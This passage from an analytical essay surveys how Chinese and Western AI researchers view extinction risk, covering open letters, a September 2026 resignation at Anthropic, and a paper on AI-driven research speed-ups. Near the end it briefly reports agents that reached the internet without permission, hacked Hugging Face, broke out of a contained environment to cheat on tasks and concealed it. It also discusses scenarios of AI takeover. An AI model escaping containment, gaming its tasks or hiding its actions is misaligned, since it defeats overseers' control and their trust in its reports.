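These objections concern the motives behind a policy and who would be disadvantaged by it. A person could accept every step of Carlsmith's argument and still refuse a slowdown that leaves her country permanently behind. The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) notes that Beijing released a new version of its own framework for AI risks while rejecting Amodei's plan.

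Senior researchers addressed the risks more directly at a forum in Hong Kong in early December. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarises a *South China Morning Post* report on the discussion. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and advises the government on AI strategy, said that "Development is paramount", but he also wanted restrictions on systems that could exceed the limits of their design or rewrite their own goals. Safety researchers worry most about such systems, so Gao seems to accept part of their argument but disagree about how much of AI development it affects.

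Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, disagreed more fundamentally. He described AI as an engineering system that people build, not an uncontrollable force of nature, and pointed to civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with innovation. His position combines the view of AI as a controllable tool, which Field found among sceptics, with Kasirzadeh's comparison to aircraft. Like hers, his comparison depends on smaller failures coming before larger ones, and Gong did call for a law requiring companies to report incidents. Xue Lan, who chaired the session, raised the difficulty for both men that the companies building the leading models may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it.

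### Explanations for the Chinese pattern

Chinese respondents are often enthusiastic about AI, but enthusiasm doesn't necessarily lead them to dismiss its risks. Zeng and Sun's respondents mostly wanted strong AI and also thought it posed an existential risk. Huang signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, but he also describes AGI as a guardian that will carry civilisation into space. Optimism may affect what people want done about a risk more than whether they believe in it. That would fit Zeng's second survey, in which many people who work on large models opposed a pause and most supported safety rules.

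State priorities push in the same direction. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the government has increasingly treated AI as an engine of economic growth since DeepSeek's R1 model succeeded in January 2025, and it wants to depend less on foreign technology, though officials have also begun to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks. Researchers who rely on state laboratories and grants have good reason to work on what the state wants, and Corvino and Li found no major state investment in safety research as of 2024. This can explain why a researcher who accepts the argument doesn't act on it. Similar pressures exist in America, where companies pay many researchers and President Trump also rejected the slowdown.

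National rivalry and disagreement with the safety argument are hard to separate in these reactions, because Amodei's proposal combined a slowdown with limits on chips for China. An experiment could separate them by randomly splitting a Chinese sample into two groups and describing the same slowdown to both. One group would be told that an American company proposed it, and the other that a UN panel did, with equal limits for every country. If support were 20% in the first group and 50% in the second, rivalry would account for much of the opposition. If it were 20% in both, most opponents would have other reasons.

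Limits on public speech make this evidence harder to interpret. Logogram explains that well-informed Chinese experts avoid contradicting the Party and sometimes repeat a message they have been given, but have considerable freedom where the leadership hasn't settled on a position. For years, it had not settled on one about AI risk. The scientists' disagreements are some evidence that they were speaking for themselves. Huang signed a call for a pause while Gao declared development paramount, which is unlikely if both were following the same official script. Logogram also doubts that the warnings were a show for foreigners, because most of the speeches were in Chinese, for Chinese audiences, and nobody promoted them abroad.

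As the official position becomes clearer, public statements will reveal less about what scientists think. If more of them warn of extinction in 2027, they may have become more worried, or *Qiushi* may have made it safer to say so. News coverage is also selective. *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理* ("Experts gather in Hong Kong to discuss global AI governance"; Xie, 2026), the state news agency's report on the first day of the Hong Kong forum, covers speeches about trustworthy AI and cooperation between universities but doesn't mention the argument over slowing down. That may just be because it concentrates on the opening speeches.

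Anonymous surveys should have less of this problem, but the students had to give their WeChat IDs to get paid, and WeChat accounts are tied to real identities. The answers on regulation and on cooperation with America are the most doubtful, because they match the government's position. A list experiment would protect respondents better. Half of them see four harmless statements and say only *how many* they agree with. The other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "China should slow its AI development even if America does not." If the first group agrees with 2.0 statements on average and the second with 2.3, about 30% agree with the sensitive statement, and nobody has revealed their own answer to it.

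Contact with foreign researchers is another possible cause of concern. Yao, Xue Lan and Zhou sat with Stuart Russell and other Western scientists who have long warned about AI on the steering committee of the *Singapore Consensus 2026* (lead writers Casper and Mindermann, 2026). Xue Lan also took part in a dialogue in Beijing in March 2024 that drew up "red lines" for AI, according to ChinaTalk's *Where Does China Stand*. Such meetings may have persuaded some participants, but organisers naturally invite people who already care about safety, the same selection problem as with the Western safety community. Huang was writing about superintelligence in 2015, years before most of these dialogues began. Some experts, especially those who took up the subject recently, may also speak about safety partly to join an international circle of far-sighted scientists, as Logogram suggests.

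Chinese researchers' distance from the English-language forums probably affects how they argue about AI risk more than whether they have heard of it. Logogram calls it silly to assume that no one in China discusses the subject. Younger researchers in particular follow the debate on X and other foreign platforms. But the blog also describes some of the senior scientists' ideas as fuzzy, as if they had never been tested in an argument on LessWrong. That could be a fair criticism of the 2021 paper, which contradicts itself on how to give AI human values. Testing on LessWrong is less fair as a general standard, because a Chinese scientist who has never read the forums might equally object that their regular users have never had to defend their assumptions to an engineer.

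If the forums were the main source of concern, Chinese researchers should be much less worried than Western ones. The student poll suggests they are and the AI Impacts results suggest otherwise, but neither is a good sample of researchers in China. Companies may offer better evidence. jacquesthibs reports that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improving AI "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs's impression is that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. Someone with that view accepts the first half of the argument's opening step, that AI will match people, but has not yet considered what follows if AI far surpasses them. A survey in Chinese could test this by asking engineers at such companies for their forecasts of AGI and superintelligence, and then for their reply to the claim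 that people would be unable to switch off a superintelligent system.

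## Open letters and public warnings by AI researchers

Open letters identify researchers who will publicly stake their reputations on a view, which anonymous surveys can't do. Surveys are better for estimating how common a view is, because nobody records who declined to sign a letter. The UCL team, for example, found 165,226 people who had posted AI papers. If 1,000 of them signed a letter, they would make up 0.6% of the total, and we would know nothing about the views of the rest.

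### What the signers of four statements agreed to

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, published the letter calling for a pause. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from AI. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement against superintelligence. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which notes that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research.

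| Statement | What signers asked for or asserted | What a signer need not believe |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter (March 2023) | Companies should stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | That extinction is the main danger |
| Extinction statement (May 2023) | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war | That extinction is likely, or that anyone should stop building AI |
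| Superintelligence statement (October 2025) | Nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it | That superintelligence is close |
| *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) | The US government should support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research | That anyone should slow down yet |

Only the extinction statement is mainly about extinction, and it gives no probability. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% could sign it, since that still means eight million expected deaths. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it and continued to build AI. None of them signed the pause letter or the superintelligence statement, whose proposals would have restricted their work.

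The July 2026 signers accepted a "real risk" that AI will develop faster than people can understand or control it. But they asked only for the means to slow down if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

A missing signature is weak evidence of disagreement, because employers can affect who signs. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent modern neural networks, still worked at Google when the pause letter appeared, and he didn't sign it. By the end of May he had left the company and signed the extinction statement.

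The July list also includes many people who aren't researchers. *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (akrolsmir, 2026) copied the list on the day it was published, when it had 1,134 names, including a recruiter, a content producer and an account executive. Almost a quarter of the signers (267) were anonymous, so some people apparently expected signing to harm them in some way, even though Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI had signed openly.

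### Why researchers signed the pause letter

*Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a course project by two MIT students, reports interviews with early signers of the pause letter. The students emailed 143 people, mostly from the first signers with public addresses, plus nearly every early signer connected with MIT. They received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 of the signers.

Almost none of these signers had hoped to bring about a six-month pause, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcome that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, of Northeastern University, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signer hadn't read the whole letter.

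The signatories wanted AI companies, regulators or the public to take notice. Some hoped to give cautious companies an excuse to slow down. Most mentioned job losses, and others worried about propaganda, fraud, chatbots that people grow too attached to, or the power of a few companies. Several complained of bad engineering, arguing that nobody would build a new kind of bridge and let the public test it. A few feared human extinction. James Koppel, who works on software quality, argued that even a 1% chance of it would be reason enough not to build more powerful systems.

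Struckman and Kupiec don't say how many people "a large majority" was. If it was 30 of the 37, that would be only about a fifth of those they emailed, and the signers who feared extinction most may have been too busy to reply. Contributors also included a psychiatry professor and a retired business-school professor. The study therefore shows that some AI researchers signed without accepting the extinction argument, and that they had thought about why, but it can't show what share of AI researchers did so.

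People can also sign a text that is milder than their own opinion. *Pacing the Frontier* made a cautious request, and 76 of its signers left comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", while Laura Weidinger of Google wrote about governance and whether AI would serve the public interest. Two other signers on the July list, Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger, became much better known in September.

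### Coxon's resignation and the researchers who backed him

Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the main training stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote on X that "the people building AI" sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before the end of the decade. He added that executives and senior researchers played down this fear to the press but had told him about it privately. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that three Anthropic researchers, including Coxon, went public that night.

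Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, replied that Coxon was right. NDTV quotes him as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to find one. He called the risk from present models low, but worried about a superintelligence that arises when AI systems repeatedly improve themselves, which he said was happening faster than Anthropic had expected.

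In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 41% of respondents put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years at 10% or more. Hubinger's estimate is far more alarming because it covers only 10 years and refers to literal death.

Coxon claimed that the people building AI sincerely fear it and that it could kill everyone by 2030. He was better placed to support the first claim, because he had worked at both companies and could report what colleagues had told him. Hubinger's reply confirms part of his account. But Coxon hadn't polled his colleagues, so "the people building AI" may mean the people he talked to. Their fear, however sincere, doesn't show that the second claim is true.

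Other researchers soon joined in. Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, saw a "meaningful risk" that people would irreversibly lose control of AI very soon (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). By November he thought AI systems might take over within six to twelve months, and he called for a pause (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Quickly, There's No Time*). Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected warnings from nine experts in the first two days, too few to show what most staff at these companies believe.

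### The paper on automated AI research

*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), published on 28 September, is a longer and more careful warning. Its 22 authors include Hinton, fellow neural-network pioneer Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark.

The argument draws on the companies' internal figures. Anthropic reported that its AI systems did 1% of its AI research and development with only high-level supervision in March 2026, and 26% by August. Only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI today, but once such systems match human experts, one company could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers.

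Whether progress then speeds up depends on the returns to research effort, or *r*. Roughly, *r* is the number of times research productivity doubles when the total effort put into research doubles. If *r* is 1.5 and AI does all the work, the AI researchers are about 2.8 times as productive by the time total effort has doubled. The next doubling takes twice as much effort, but they finish it in about 70% of the time the previous one took, and each later doubling is faster still. If *r* were 0.7, they would be only 1.6 times as productive, and each doubling would take longer than the one before.

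*"AI教父"Hinton首篇RSI论文* (roughly, "'Godfather of AI' Hinton's first paper on recursive self-improvement"), by 董静, reports that the returns to AI research, *r*, were between about 1.2 and 1.9 in historical data from three areas of the field. If such returns continued after full automation, AI progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

The authors call this outcome far from certain. *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026) lists some things that could prevent it, such as a shortage of computing power, tasks that resist automation and long training runs. The historical estimates also come from research that people did, and the returns may change when AI does the research.

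The idea of such a speed-up was not new to mainstream researchers. In 2023 the median AI Impacts respondent already gave about even odds to a similar argument about technological progress in general. The newer evidence is about how much research AI already does. Even if the authors are right about the speed, the resulting systems wouldn't necessarily have bad goals. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) notes that the authors treat human extinction as the most extreme possible outcome of a loss of control. They put no probability on it. They also wrote in a personal capacity, so the paper doesn't commit OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft to anything.

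### Safety researchers and mainstream researchers among the signers

Hubinger and Christiano belonged to the AI safety community long before 2026, so their warnings are weak evidence of opinion outside it. Coxon's job was to make models more capable, so he was a mainstream researcher by occupation, regardless of what he had read.

The July list includes researchers from both inside and outside the safety community. Joe Carlsmith, who set out the six premises, signed as an Anthropic employee. Alignment researchers such as Jan Leike of Anthropic and Rohin Shah of Google also signed. Signers from outside the safety community include Ross Girshick, known for his work on detecting objects in images, and Julian Schrittwieser, who worked on DeepMind's game-playing systems. Nobody can count the two groups exactly, because many entries give only a name and an employer. Some people have also moved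 from one group to the other. Sam Bowman, who once wrote an essay explaining AI safety to his fellow language researchers, signed as a member of Anthropic.

Mainstream scientists are easier to find in the September paper's author list. Hinton and Bengio spent decades on neural networks before they began to warn about them. Andrew Barto helped found reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The paper's first two authors, Alan Chan and Christoph Winter, work on AI governance.

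Barto had also signed the pause letter and spoken to Struckman and Kupiec in 2023. At that time he complained about careless engineering and propaganda, but he also said that a system may optimise exactly what its designers specified and still not do what they want. Three years later he put his name to a paper that mentions extinction. He may have become more worried, or held much the same view throughout. His case shows the risk of sorting signers into those who care about present harms and those who care about future ones.

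The same well-known researchers keep signing these warnings. Hinton and Dawn Song, a computer security specialist at Berkeley who is also a vice president at Meta, had already warned of extreme risks in *Science* in May 2024, along with Stuart Russell and China's Andrew Yao (University of Oxford, 2024). Five statements signed by Hinton still reflect only one person's opinion. The November 2026 survey on slowing frontier AI could be better evidence of what the field thinks, but only once its sample is known.

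### Replies from sceptical researchers

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised language models for years, answered Coxon within two days. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030* (Marcus, 2026), he defends Coxon against personal attacks and accepts his account as evidence of what many people at the two companies probably think. But he considers some of the warning speculative and outside Coxon's expertise. Like Timnit Gebru, he also argues that constant talk of extinction has made it harder to deal with the harms AI already causes.

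LeCun was blunter. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that Amodei was "deluded".

The computer scientist Cal Newport was most shocked by Hubinger's reply. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* (Newport), he recalls a former OpenAI engineer who in 2023 was certain that runaway self-improvement was only months away. That false alarm is a reason to trust insiders' predicted dates less, though it is only one engineer's mistake. Newport's title also suggests a moral objection that people who believe such things shouldn't be building AI, which someone who accepts every step of the safety argument could also make.

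In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (Hall), computer security experts argue that the incidents on record call for tighter oversight, not panic. Many of Gates's interviewees gave a similar answer in 2022, that engineers will find the faults and fix them, but the security experts were now responding to real failures. Over the summer, about 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents had reached the internet without permission, and in the same episode AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

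CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes two interpretations of the same trend, researchers' growing use of AI. Some observers see the start of a feedback loop, while others compare it to the move from machine code to modern programming languages, which made work much more convenient but left people in charge. A figure such as Anthropic's 26% is consistent with either interpretation, at least until AI also chooses which experiments to run.

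### Access, company culture and commercial interest

Company researchers may be more alarmed because they see models before release, along with figures that outsiders get months later, if at all. Of the 25 researchers whom Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed in 2025, 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most advanced systems for internal use. Some signers say that what they saw changed their minds. Matthew Rahtz, who works at Google and had spent three years evaluating AI's capabilities, called the recent pace "a shock". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that a few months' progress convinced him that preventing risks would require slowing down.

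Insiders, though, see most clearly how fast AI is improving. That supports the first claim of the safety argument, that capable AI will be built. It is much weaker evidence about what goals a superintelligence would have, since nobody has one to examine. The Hugging Face episode bears more directly on control. Martin explains in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the agents broke out of a contained environment to cheat on their tasks and concealed it. But two non-profits have published a report on the episode, so outsiders can study it too.

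Access also doesn't reliably predict worry. LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta and doesn't fear extinction from AI, while Hinton gave his strongest warnings after leaving Google.

Company culture probably explains part of the pattern. Anthropic's staff made up 533 of the 1,134 names on the July list, or 47%, though Google employs many times more people. Anthropic has long presented itself as the company most concerned with safety (Fortune, 2026), so it attracts people who already share that concern. Anthropic's culture can't explain the other 601 signers, who worked elsewhere. But OpenAI and DeepMind also began with people who took AGI seriously, and anyone who finds the idea silly has less reason to apply.

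Selection can explain a lasting difference between companies and universities. It is a weaker explanation for a change within a few months, such as Amodei's, or for so many people speaking up in one week of September. Imitation might explain that week, because once Hubinger had agreed with Coxon in public, others could do the same with less risk to their careers. The number of warnings may therefore have risen much faster than the number of worried people.

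Commercial interest could distort opinion in either direction. A company that calls its technology dangerously powerful is also advertising it, and limits on everyone's progress could protect the companies already ahead. Even the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, advises readers to treat company insiders' predictions with caution because insiders have an incentive to create hype. But fear can also bring regulation and drive away investors, so a company may prefer to sound calm, as Coxon accuses executives of doing.

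The events of September don't fit the advertising theory well. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before he would have received his first Anthropic shares, so he gave up money to say what he did. AI shares fell after Amodei's essay, according to Martin. A company that competes on safety gains little when its head of alignment science admits that it has no plan for superintelligence. Robert O'Callahan, a Google engineer who signed in July, insists in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that every signatory he knows is sincere.

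Sincere people can still be wrong, and their interests can affect both what they fear and what they propose. The company leaders support a slowdown that also binds their rivals, and each company would lose less from that than from slowing down alone. Sceptics have interests too. LeCun now runs his own AI company, AMI Labs, and Marcus has staked his reputation on the limits of language models.

An anonymous survey within a single company could distinguish between these explanations better than any open letter. At Anthropic, recruiters and researchers who train models work in the same culture and both benefit from a higher share price, but the researchers see far more of the unreleased systems. If the researchers were much more worried than the recruiters, access would be a likely reason, especially if the gap widened after each new model. If both groups were equally worried, culture or money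 would look more important. The July list includes both kinds of employee, but it omits everyone who chose not to sign.
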